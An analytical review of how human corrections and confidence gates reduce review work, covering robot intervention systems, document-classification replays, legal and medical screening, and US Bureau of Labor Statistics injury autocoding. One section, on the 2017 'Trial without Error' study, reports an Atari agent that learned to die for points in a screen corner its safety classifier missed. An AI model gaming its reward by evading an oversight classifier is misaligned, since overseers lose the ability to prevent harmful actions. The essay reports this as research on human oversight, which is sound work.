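Trials with real people have been small. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 participants solved one problem in each of three sessions, working both with a standard language-model agent and with one that remembered earlier sessions. By the third session, conversations with the agent that had memory took 6 and 4 turns in the study's two settings, compared with 10 and 8 for the standard agent. This is close to a comparison with a frozen model, and the saving is large. But participants adopted their preferences for the study, and these are probably easier to learn than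 the standards of a real job. The trial took only about an hour and a half per person. Turn counts also don't include the time people spend reading each reply.

*ReforMe* (2026) tested a tool that takes a correction made in one document and applies it to the same element in others. The 12 participants rated the effort of making repeated changes at 3.42 on average with the tool, compared with 4.92 with an ordinary chat assistant. Some also noticed missed or inconsistent changes, so a careful user would still have to check every document. The tool differed from the chat assistant in other ways too, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to reusing corrections alone.

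Participants are harder to keep in longer trials. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) reports a five-day pilot in which three of the seven participants stopped after the first day.

### How a robot operator's interventions become training data

A robot's operator can correct an action while it is happening. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes control when it seems about to fail. The arm first learns a task, such as fitting gears onto shafts or packing coffee pods, from 30 to 80 human demonstrations. It then works under supervision, and each round of work supplies data for training the next version.

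Sirius sorts the recorded steps into four classes: the original demonstrations, the operator's interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention, and the robot's other actions. Those 15 actions cover about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time, and probably include the mistake, so Sirius excludes them from training. Interventions make up a small part of the recordings but receive half of the total weight. As with DAgger, the robot learns how to act in situations its own mistakes create.

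The most useful runs were those in which the operator had intervened most. Liu and colleagues limited the system's memory to 500 runs, about 15% of what it had gathered on one simulated task. Keeping the runs with the most interventions worked at least as well as keeping them all, and training reached a high success rate twice as fast.

Liu and colleagues measured human workload by the intervention ratio, the share of recorded steps in which the operator was in control. The ratio fell between round 0 and round 3 on two simulated and two real tasks, and it fell further than with an earlier method that weighted the data less finely. On the gear task, the operator intervened often during ten runs in round 0 and very little during ten runs in round 3.

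Only one operator supervised each task, and that person might have intervened less because they got used to the robot. But the robot's success rate without help also rose over the rounds, so at least part of the drop in interventions came from the robot improving.

A lower intervention ratio made each round longer, because a round lasted until the operator had supplied a fixed number of intervention steps, equal to a third of the steps in the original demonstrations. If the ratio fell from 30% to 10%, for example, the robot would have to work three times as long to collect the same number of intervention steps, and the operator would have to watch the whole time.

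### Intervening and watching

In review-pipeline terms, watching the robot is a review and intervening is a correction. Sirius lowered the correction rate, but the review rate stayed at 100% because the operator had to watch constantly. An operator who intervenes for 10% of an eight-hour shift still works eight hours, the same as one who intervenes for 30%, although the robot may complete more tasks in that time. To save hours, the system needs something like a confidence gate, so that people can do other work until it alerts them.

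*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adds such a gate, a failure detector. The robot's control network condenses camera images into lists of numbers, and the detector compares those from the run so far with those from every human demonstration. It raises a warning if even the closest demonstration is a worse match than the closest one in nearly all successful runs. The robot's request for help then joins a queue, and the next free operator takes control. If the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene.

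Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango into a drawer and folding a towel. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds, retraining the robot twice. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and by 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA's success rate also improved more than four times as much as Sirius's.

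These figures overstate the gap in human effort. ARMADA needed more intervention than Sirius in the first round because of its procedure for moving back and resetting, so its intervention had more room to drop. The paper's summary mentions a more than twofold reduction in intervention, but this compares the sizes of the two drops and does not mean that ARMADA's operators ended up intervening half as often.

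Once people stop watching, any failure the detector misses becomes an escaped error. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across the four tasks. In one comparison with other detectors, it caught 98% of failed runs on the marble task but only 78% on the mug task, where it also raised false alarms in 18% of successful runs. At those rates, if 40 of 100 mug runs failed, the detector would miss about 9 failures and call operators needlessly about 11 times. It can also report a subtle failure late or raise a false alarm when a run takes unusually long.

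Setting up the detector also takes work. In each round, Yu and colleagues ran 30 episodes per task to set the warning threshold, then 30 more to test the detector and collect training data. Someone has to determine whether each of the first 30 succeeded, and people still have to put the objects back by hand after a failure.

A detector lets one person supervise several robots, but it doesn't necessarily reduce that person's work. When Yu and colleagues ran three towel-folding robots at once, the operator intervened more than twice as much as with one robot in the same amount of time, and the robots learned faster.

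After retraining, the robot still failed at times because it misjudged which way a mug was turned or how deeply it had gripped a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the robot's perception and doubt that correcting its movements can fully fix the problem. Such failures would keep the intervention rate above zero however many corrections people supplied.

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Sirius for fleets of robots that also has automatic warnings. People watched the robots full-time in the first round because the system had no record yet of what they considered a failure. In the next two rounds, the system called them only when it predicted a failure or an unfamiliar situation. Robots and people together succeeded in more than 95% of runs, and success per intervention rose.

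The fleet system loosens its warning criteria for tasks that are going well, so some of the fall in requests comes from the design and is not evidence of learning. However, the robots' success without human help also improved, by 13% in simulation and 45% on real tasks.

Software can also do the correcting. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a robot arm on five real tasks with a person in control for 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% for an earlier method that relied on an operator for all corrections. The new system still needed about as much help overall, since people and two automatic helpers together controlled the arm for 56% of the steps. One helper steered the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, and the other ran a program of movements for the task. Without the program, the robot never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested.

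The fall from 54% to 0.77% therefore mostly reflects a transfer of work from people to software. Learning did reduce the need for help during training. On a ring-moving task, the learned controller's share of the work rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. A human override remained available throughout, and the 0.77% excludes any time a person spent standing by.

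### An early attempt to replace the watcher

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to replace the human overseer with a machine. They trained programs to play three Atari games and defined certain events as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over permanently, while the program trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

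In Pong and Space Invaders, where catastrophes were easy to recognise, the classifier blocked all of them. In Road Runner, an early version of the classifier failed. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a way to do so in a corner of the screen where the classifier did not recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of a program without supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. With the retrained classifier, the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been.

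Even in Pong, the classifier had to stay in place to block catastrophic actions. After mastering the game, the program still attempted one about once in a hundred games, because further training made it forget the earlier penalties.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how the human labour would grow in harder settings. Suppose the classifier needs N examples of catastrophes, a person takes t seconds to judge each observation, and one observation in ρ is a catastrophe. The watching time is then

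C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000, so collecting 120 examples at that stage would take about 110 days of non-stop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where programs might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, the estimate was at least a year.

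The formula applies to any system that needs a certain number of corrections while a person watches everything. As errors become rarer, each correction takes more watching time. For the same reason, a round in Sirius takes longer when the intervention ratio is lower. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling a person only when the program approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation, much as ARMADA and the fleet system later did. They warned that if the aim is to prevent every catastrophe, the rule for calling must never miss one. ARMADA's detector caught 78% of failures on the mug task, which is far below that standard.

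### Short trials on fixed tasks

All these trials, like the illustrative pipeline in the previous section, were too short to show whether a falling rate will level off. The patent trial lasted five days, the professional translators edited 300 sentences each, and the robots in Sirius and ARMADA went through two or three rounds of retraining. Commercial editing-time records can cover longer periods, but with less control over what else changes.

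The tasks also stayed the same. Within each round, Yu and colleagues started every run with the robot and objects in identical positions, which makes comparisons fairer but removes much of the variety that produces new errors in a workplace. They tested one change of setting by training the towel-folding robots in three scenes with different distractions and testing them in a fourth. Success in the fourth scene rose steadily over three rounds, so some of the learning carried over. However, a new scene is a much smaller change than new products or new rules.

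Few people took part in the robot and game studies. Sirius had one operator per task, the fleet study had five operators, and two of the researchers monitored the Atari games. Liu and colleagues warn that the Sirius results may reflect one person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk. The intervention rate depends on the operator as well as the robot, since a tired or overconfident operator who overlooks failures will also intervene less.

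## Replays of recorded document and image streams

In a replay, researchers take documents or images whose right answers they already have and feed them to the system in a fixed order. Low confidence on an item triggers a request for a label, and the system receives the stored answer. A replay can follow a learning system through far more items than a five-day trial because it needs no participants. Researchers can also easily run a frozen copy of the system on the same items with the same thresholds for comparison.

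The weakness of replays is that the simulated reviewer answers instantly, so they count labels rather than hours. Some replays also leave out work that a real reviewer would have to do. In the factory-defect simulation, Abbas and colleagues compared the detector's outputs with the known answers and showed the simulated inspector only the wrong ones. On images of toothbrushes, about 13 labels chosen this way (43% of the total) helped the detector almost as much as labelling all 29 or so images. A real inspector would also have to look at correct outputs to find the errors, so the saving would be smaller.

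On six of 15 product types in the same replay, the basic version kept improving on the images under review while its average performance on other images got worse. An operator who watched only the reviewed images would have thought the corrections were working. Corrections helped most at the beginning. Detectors built from ten examples improved significantly on 12 product types, whereas fully trained detectors, with redundant patches filtered out, improved on only four.

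### HIRA on 30,233 trade-finance documents

Tian and colleagues started HIRA, the bank's document-sorting system, with 648 labelled documents, about eight per category. They then ran 30,233 other documents from the bank's production stream through it. A real reviewer labelled the documents that HIRA queued, so this test is only partly a simulation. The reviewer handled 1,945 documents in about six working days, roughly a minute and a half each if the days were eight hours long.

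The 67.5% threshold at the first gate applies to a category's share of the matching score. In each of HIRA's three searches, a match at rank r adds to its category's score in proportion to 1/(10 + r), which is 1/11 for first place and 1/20 for tenth.

When Tian and colleagues asked small language models for a numerical confidence at the second gate, the answers clustered at 0.950, the threshold given in the instructions, so they had the model choose one of five confidence levels instead. By the end of the run, 61.6% of documents passed the first gate and the language model settled another 32.2%, leaving 6.2% for the reviewer.

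A reviewed document enters the memory with a weight of

w = e^(−m/0.1)

where m is the right category's share of the matching score minus the share of its strongest rival. The weight cannot go below 0.1 or above 10. If the right category had 30% of the score and a wrong one had 45%, the new entry counts about 4.5 times as much as an ordinary one. If the right category was already 10 points ahead, the entry counts only 0.37 times as much.

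HIRA keeps its counts of confused categories in a confusion graph. If reviewers have checked n proposals of one category and k of them really belonged to a certain other category, HIRA estimates the chance of that confusion as

(k + 0.1)/(n + 8)

where the 8 is 0.1 for each of the 80 categories. Above 15%, the system adds the distinguishing words to the language model's instructions. One confusion in one case gives 12% and two in two cases give 21%, so a single mistake is not enough to trigger the change.

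The table below shows how the frozen versions of the memory scored on 1,714 held-out documents. A category's F1 score is high only if the system finds most of that category's documents and puts few other documents in it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all categories, with rare categories counting as much as common ones.

| Documents reviewed so far | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1, 38 rarest categories |
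|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0% | 0.792 | 0.695 |
| 200 | 89.3% | 0.810 | 0.687 |
| 600 | 91.2% | 0.826 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 0.845 | 0.667 |
| 1,945 | 92.7% | 0.855 | 0.701 |

The paper's headline result is a rise in macro-F1 from 0.622, for a language model without HIRA's memory, to 0.855. Corrections account for about 6 of those 23 points. Accuracy stopped rising after 1,000 reviews, so nearly half of the reviewer's work did not improve it. Macro-F1 rose by another point, though three runs of the final version differed by up to 0.6 points. Performance on the rarest categories, which make up about a tenth of the documents, barely changed.

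Tian and colleagues report that the review rate fell from about 18.8% to about 6.2%. This is hard to reconcile with a gradual decline, because the average rate was 6.4% (1,945 reviews of 30,233 documents). If the rate fell steadily to 6.2% and then stayed there, the whole fall must have happened in the first 1,100 or so documents, after about 140 reviews. At that point accuracy had risen by about one percentage point at most. The next 1,800 reviews would then have improved accuracy considerably without lowering the review rate.

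An early fall in the reported rate seems more likely than the alternative, that the rate is a running average over all documents so far. A running average should have ended at 6.4%. On the paper's public benchmark, the final rate was 18.6% and the average was 24.8%, so the figure there was not a running average. Common document types may have filled the memory quickly, since 17 of the 80 categories account for about 60% of the volume. Running the same documents with the starting memory and then with the final memory, and counting how many go to review each time, would settle the question.

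Tian and colleagues also do not report how many of the automatically accepted documents were wrong, but their other figures set limits on the number. The final version mislabelled 7.3% of the test documents, and 6.2% of documents went to the reviewer. Even if every reviewed document had been an error, another 1.1% of all documents would have been wrong and accepted without review. In a stream of 30,233 documents, that is at least 330 unreviewed errors, and there could be as many as 2,200 if none of the reviewed documents was an error.

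### What a looser gate and a shorter memory cost

The public benchmark has ten categories of scanned documents, such as letters, memos and forms. Tian and colleagues ran 2,086 of these documents through HIRA with different settings, using stored labels in place of a reviewer.

| Second gate | Old corrections fade | Documents labelled | Final macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Slowly | 518 (24.8%) | 0.942 |
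| 0.90 | Slowly | 265 (13%) | 0.907 |
| 0.90 | Quickly | 862 (41%) | 0.930 |

With the stricter gate, HIRA matched the macro-F1 of a version that had labels for all 2,086 documents. The looser gate reduced review work but lowered macro-F1 by 3.5 points. Part of that loss came from having fewer corrections to learn from. With the language model switched off, the search stage scored 0.869 instead of 0.914. A looser gate therefore reduces review work now but slows the learning that might reduce it further later. The test set had only 279 documents, so small differences between settings mean little.

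With the gate held at 0.90, making old corrections fade quickly more than tripled the number of documents that needed a label. The fading had no benefit on this benchmark because the documents did not change over time. A bank whose templates change needs to discard old examples, so its review rate would probably be higher than the rate measured on a fixed benchmark.

### Camera-trap images and new species

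The bank's categories stayed the same throughout the replay. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, tested what happens when new categories appear, using photographs from motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. They trained a model on 26 categories, mostly animal species, and then gave it a second batch of photographs that added 15 categories. People labelled the images on which the model had low confidence, and the researchers retrained the model on those labels and its own confident answers.

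The review rate did not fall in Miao and colleagues' study. The first model sent 20.5% of its test images to people, and 21.3% of the second batch. After retraining, it sent about 28% of a test set covering all 41 categories, and 21.3% of 623,333 images collected later. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the task had become harder and the researchers had set a new confidence threshold for the retrained model. Also, only the last set came from a later period, since the first two batches were random splits of one collection, arranged to imitate successive periods.

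Labelling only the flagged images still took much less work than labelling everything would have. Miao and colleagues estimate that one expert needs about 200 working days to label a million images. At that pace, labelling the whole later collection would take 125 days and labelling only the flagged images would take 27, though the flagged images are harder and probably take longer.

Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 accepted images and found 88.6% of the labels correct. If that rate holds for all of the roughly 490,000 images the model accepted, about 56,000 are mislabeled. Ecologists may be able to accept that error rate when estimating animal numbers, but it would probably be too high for a bank.

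Miao and colleagues also compared their model with one trained on human labels for the whole second batch. Their model was slightly more accurate when averaged over the 41 categories (77.2% against 75.8%), but 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate on the four most common categories, which supply about two-thirds of the images. The average doesn't show this because it gives each category equal weight, although the batch had 42 images of lions and 17,400 of warthogs.

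The choice of confidence score greatly affected how often the model flagged new species for review. With a conventional score, the first model flagged 59% of test images from categories it had never seen. With a score designed to detect unfamiliar images, it flagged 90%, and the overall review rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points. In the later collection, the retrained model flagged 20 of 24 images of African wild dogs and 4 of 5 images of leopards, two species new to the data.

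Some of the stored answers were wrong. Volunteers had labelled one image as a warthog, but experts confirmed the model's answer, a vervet monkey in the corner of the frame. A replay that treats the stored answers as correct would count the model's correct answer as an error, and might train the model on the volunteers' mistake.

The same cameras supplied images for training and testing, so the replay did not test the model at new locations. This could matter because image classifiers tend to overfit to the backgrounds at particular camera locations, according to *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019).

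### Legal review, where the relevant documents run out

Companies in a lawsuit have to find the documents the other side has asked for, often a few thousand among several hundred thousand. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, replayed eight such searches. In their method, continuous active learning, reviewers first label 1,000 documents from a keyword search, and a model trained on those labels ranks the rest. Reviewers then read the 1,000 documents the model rates most likely to be relevant, the model retrains on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. The aim is for people to read the relevant documents as early as possible, whereas a confidence gate would send them the documents the model is least sure about.

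When the model learned continuously, reviewers found 75% of the relevant documents after reading between 4,000 and 18,000 documents, or 0.8% to 4.4% of each collection. The collections ranged from about 294,000 to 1.1 million documents. When the model learned from randomly chosen documents and then stopped, reviewers had to read between 7,000 and 99,000 to find as many, even with the best stopping point chosen in hindsight. Training on the documents the model was least sure about worked nearly as well as continuous learning, but only if training stopped at the right time. In one case, stopping after 2,000 labels instead of 5,000 raised the total reading from 7,000 documents to 237,000.

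The simulated reviewer in these replays made mistakes, because its stored answers came from earlier human reviews. In one case, only 31% of the documents that the reviewer had marked relevant met the final standard. The method worked despite these errors. But the simulated reviewer always gave a document the same label, whereas a real reviewer's label might depend on the order of the documents or on how many relevant ones had come up recently.

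Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested an improved version on 211 search topics, including news stories. Starting from a single relevant example, it found at least as many relevant documents as the earlier version for the same amount of reading on almost all topics. On a few topics it found hardly anything beyond that first example, a failure that users would notice quickly. Having people help choose the documents did not necessarily improve results. In a 2016 evaluation described by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, a fully automatic baseline scored 0.71, and two methods with human assistance scored 0.67 and 0.51.

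### Knowing when to stop

In the 2014 replays, new relevant documents became noticeably rarer once reviewers had found about 70% of them. But in a real case, reviewers don't know what percentage they have found, because nobody knows how many relevant documents are still unread. In an older experiment that Cormack and Grossman recount, lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

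A long run of relevant documents followed by a sharp drop in how often they appear suggests that reviewers have found most of them. But in 2015, Cormack and Grossman knew of no reliable, efficient way to estimate how many were left. When relevant documents are rare, reviewers have to read a large random sample to find even a few. If one unread document in 500 is relevant, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two.

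Two papers question whether reviewers should aim for a fixed percentage. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop once the studies already read contain enough information for a decision. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this substantially reduced the reading and led to the same conclusion as the full evidence in most cases. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the value of further reading against its cost. Under the costs and benefits the paper assumed, its rules generally did better than those that aim for a fixed percentage.

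Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, tested continuous active learning on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, all of which contract lawyers had labelled. They found that a variant trained on 2,000 of those labels did about as well as a commercial generative AI tool working from written prompts. This is a single case, but it suggests that good instructions can replace some of the labels that such systems used to need.

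The lawyers' own judgments limited the result more than the choice of system did. An expert independently labelled 1,000 random documents and considered 73 relevant. The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had accepted. If the lawyers made the final decisions, no system could find more than about two-thirds of the documents the expert considered relevant. A replay that used the expert's labels for both training and testing would not have shown this limit.

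Review ends in these cases because few relevant documents remain, whether or not the model could be trusted to work alone. Cormack and Grossman point out that the amount of reading depends mainly on the number of relevant documents. Adding a million irrelevant ones would add little work, but the full collection of 1.4 million, if it had the same proportion of relevant documents, could take about ten times as much work. In an endless stream, relevant items keep arriving, so the number of reviews can fall only if people let the model decide more items by itself or if fewer items arrive.

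### Medical literature, finite and endless

Researchers reviewing medical evidence also search a finite collection, but a much smaller one. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites a median of 2,928 records per review, about 1% of which reach the final summary. The first 1,000 documents in the 2014 legal method would be about a third of such a collection, leaving fewer records on which the model's learning could reduce human work.

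Cochrane publishes systematic reviews and also keeps registers of new studies, so it has to screen records continually. *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* (Thomas, McDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that discards records unlikely to report a randomised trial. Volunteers check the rest, and their labels help update the classifier. The threshold has to let at least 99% of trials through. In a test on 44,007 studies from published reviews, the classifier kept 99.5% and lost 224.

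In 2018, the classifier spared volunteers 185,039 of 449,480 records, which implies that they reviewed 59%. Nobody can tell from one year's figure whether the volunteers' labels were lowering that rate. People also have to review any record with a very short abstract or none. About a quarter of the studies in the test collection were of this kind, and if the classifier had handled them too, it would have kept only 94% of all the studies.

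The 2025 validation study *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier* found that the best database search filters removed more records than the classifier, and that using both reduced the work further with a slight loss of relevant studies. A search filter is a fixed query, so the work it saves does not come from reviewers' corrections.

Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register*, kept their records in order of arrival. They trained a classifier on records up to mid-October 2020, used records from the next six weeks to set its threshold, and tested it on records from January 2021. The classifier did not learn during the test, so the result shows how a frozen system performs as the stream changes. It would have saved 29.1% of the screening work in the six weeks used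 to set the threshold and 24.1% in January.

This fall came from a change in the mix of records, not from a worse classifier. The classifier discarded 46% of the ineligible records in both periods, but the share of eligible records, which people have to see anyway, rose from 37% to 49%. The review rate therefore rose from 71% to 76%, and an operator who looked only at that rate might have blamed the model.

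The classifier missed 25 of the 2,310 eligible records in January. Three of these were about virus mutations, a subject that Shemilt and colleagues think was probably missing from the training records, so they recommend retraining periodically. Retraining may prevent such misses, but as long as half of the records are eligible, even a perfect classifier of this kind could remove only half of the work.

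## Ten years of automatic injury coding at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The mix of records reaching the Cochrane COVID-19 classifier changed within months. Over ten years the changes are larger, and include new kinds of case and new rules for labelling them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has run an automatic injury coding system since 2014 and publishes the share of coding the system does each year.

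### Six codes for each injury

BLS surveys employers every year about injuries and illnesses at work. Employers describe each case in a few short answers, and BLS turns them into six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (the object or substance that did the harm) and any secondary source. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained her lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped. The event is "overexertion in catching" and the source is the patient.

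Before automatic coding, coders had to choose from about 840 occupation codes, 440 event codes and 1,400 source codes, according to a 2013 talk by Alexander Measure, the BLS economist who led much of the automation work. *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013) estimates that this took about five minutes a case, or more than 20,000 hours a year. Measure's later *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* estimates 25,000 hours for about 300,000 cases, plus many more hours to find and correct errors. Simple rules would not have helped much, because the 10,325 cases involving janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey had more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of those cases had a title containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

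The first automatic coder used logistic regression, which learns from previously coded cases how strongly each word or pair of words points to each code. For a new case, it estimates the probability of every possible code and assigns the most probable one only if that probability is high enough. This check applies to each of a case's codes separately, so the model may assign five codes and leave the sixth to a person. People therefore send back mostly labels for the codes the model didn't assign, along with any changes they make to automatic codes.

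### A gate set by comparison with human coders

Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains how to choose the threshold. For each possible threshold, the method takes the model's code when the model gives it a probability above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then compares the combined set with codes that experts have agreed on. The best threshold is the one whose combined set matches the experts' codes most closely overall.

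This rule differs from requiring, say, 95% accuracy. Suppose the model gives its code a 60% chance of being right, and people get only half of such cases right. Accepting the model's codes improves the statistics, even though four in ten will be wrong. The amount of work left to people therefore depends on their accuracy as well as the model's.

To get the expert codes, BLS drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey. Three experts in different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or consulting one another, and the national office settled their disagreements. The table shows the share of codes that Measure found correct when each method coded every case, with no threshold. The manual process includes the usual automated checks and the reviews by regional and national staff.

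| Code | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | not available | 85.0% |

Both models did better than the manual process on every code they handled. An earlier comparison in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* was less convincing because it counted a code as correct if it matched the one BLS staff had originally assigned. A model trained on the staff's work could score well by repeating their mistakes. The expert codes are a fairer test, but the test cases came from a year that was also in the training data, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models handle change.

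Many of the errors concern fine distinctions. When Measure compared only the first two digits of each event code, the manual process's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 82.1%, and the neural network's was 86.7%. Other errors have no clear remedy because some cases fit more than one code. A worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupations. When the experts coded the same cases, they agreed with one another only 70.4% of the time on average.

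Unlike a strict gate, one that only requires the model to match human coders can accept disputed cases like these, because a person would often do no better. This may explain how BLS could automate more than 90% of its codes even though its experts disagreed so often.

### The yearly record

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. SOII is the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. The last column is a simple average of the percentages for the six codes.

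| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 14% | 25% | 0% | 42% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% | 0% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 74% | 0% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
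| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

People assigned about 96% of the codes in 2014 and 8% in 2022. In 2023 their share rose to 19%, higher than in 2019, despite four more years of labelled cases and a newer algorithm.

### How much of the rise came from learning

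Much of the rise in automatic coding came from BLS's decisions about when to open each code to automation. The automated share for secondary source went from 0% to 91% in 2019, which accounts for 15 of the 17 points the average rose that year. If each code had stayed at the share it reached in its first year of automation, the 2019 average would have been about 42%, half the actual figure. The model reached those first-year shares by learning from cases that people had coded in the ordinary way, before a gate selected which cases they would code.

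In 2018, BLS replaced logistic regression with a neural network that reads each word letter by letter and takes account of word order. The average for the five codes already open rose from 61% to 81% in one year. Nature and part of body, which had stayed at 70% and 68% for two years, both rose above 90%.

Better software can produce a jump like that without any new labels. When Measure trained both kinds of model on the same 1.3 million cases, the neural network made 24% fewer errors on average. But BLS may also have changed its thresholds in 2018, so the algorithm may not account for the whole jump.

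The third algorithm was a transformer. BLS took an open-source language model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on coded injury cases (Oh 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). The share of event codes assigned automatically rose from 73% in 2019 to 95% in 2021, and the share of source codes rose from 71% to 94%. Oh dates the switch to 2021, but a BLS submission to the government office that approves surveys dates it to 2020.

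The opening of new codes and the 2018 jump together account for about 59 of the 85 points reached by 2019. The other 26 points could reflect additional labels, looser thresholds or growing trust in the system. According to Oh, BLS at first used the model only to review human codes and then gradually expanded its role, so some of the later growth may be work the model could already have done. BLS does not appear to have published a test of a model that was not retrained, such as the 2018 network run on later cases without the later labels.

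Every version of the model needed human labels, but the rise from 4% to 92% greatly overstates what each year's new labels added. The two reversals are better evidence of how much they added.

### COVID-19 and the 2020 reversal

Measure had warned in 2013 that the model could not interpret words missing from its training data, and that people would have to handle cases containing them. COVID-19 produced many such cases in 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* explains that staff manually coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because these cases were both new and common. This keyword rule overrode the confidence gate, so staff coded these cases regardless of the model's confidence.

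The average automatic share fell from 85% to 66%, so the share of codes left to people more than doubled. The model still assigned nature codes in 73% of cases, so the rule covered at most 27%. If nothing else changed for nature codes after 2019, the rule covered about 22%. That would have cut the automatic share of event codes from 73% to 57%, but it fell only to 66%, so the model was probably also assigning event codes in more of the other cases.

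The codes that people assigned in 2020 then became training data, and by 2021 the average was 92%. Staff coded a new type of case for a year, and the model then coded most cases of that type. This is the clearest sign in the record that people's labels reduced later human work.

Other changes make this an imperfect experiment. The transformer was introduced at about the same time, and BLS also chose to lift the keyword rule. In 2021, the survey began to collect details of injuries that led only to a job transfer or restricted duties. Occupation codes recovered only to 81%, nine percentage points below their 2019 level, and BLS does not explain why.

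### New codes and the 2023 reversal

In 2023 BLS adopted a new version of the classification it uses for everything except occupation, though the cases themselves stayed much the same. It had to translate its old training labels into the new codes, and some did not translate well. If a new version splits an old code in two, for example, the old label doesn't show which of the new codes is right.

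The share of codes assigned automatically fell most for nature of injury, from 95% to 72%, so the share left to people rose from 5% to 28%. On 200,000 cases, people would assign 56,000 of these codes instead of 10,000.

Occupation codes are a rough control because their classification did not change that year. The share of them assigned automatically rose from 83% to 89%, while the share for the other five types of code fell by 8 to 23 points. Vaguer descriptions from employers or a stricter gate for all codes would probably have lowered the share for occupation too, so the new classification scheme is the most likely cause of the fall.

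Changing the scheme does not always have this effect. The survey adopted a new occupation classification in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook, and the automatic share of occupation codes rose that year from 86% to 90%. Presumably most of the old occupation labels were easier to convert to the new classification.

In 2017 Measure warned that new classifications might force BLS back to manual coding until it had enough new labels. He also expected neural networks to reduce this problem, because part of what they learn doesn't depend on the codes. For instance, the network had learned to treat "RN", "Nurses" and "nursing" as similar, which is useful under any classification. The model still assigned 81% of codes in the first year under the new classification.

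Recovery has been slower than after 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics submission *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* reports an average of 84% for the 2024 survey while collection was still under way. By then BLS had added the 2023 cases to the training data, and the model had regained 3 of the 11 points it lost. BLS expects it to return to earlier levels "over the coming years".

The difference makes sense because the pandemic added one new type of case and left most of the old labels valid, while the new scheme made many old labels less reliable at once, across hundreds of codes, some of them rare. The review rate levels off under steady distribution shift, but the changes at BLS came in sudden steps, so the human share dropped between them and then jumped.

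### Checks on the automatic codes

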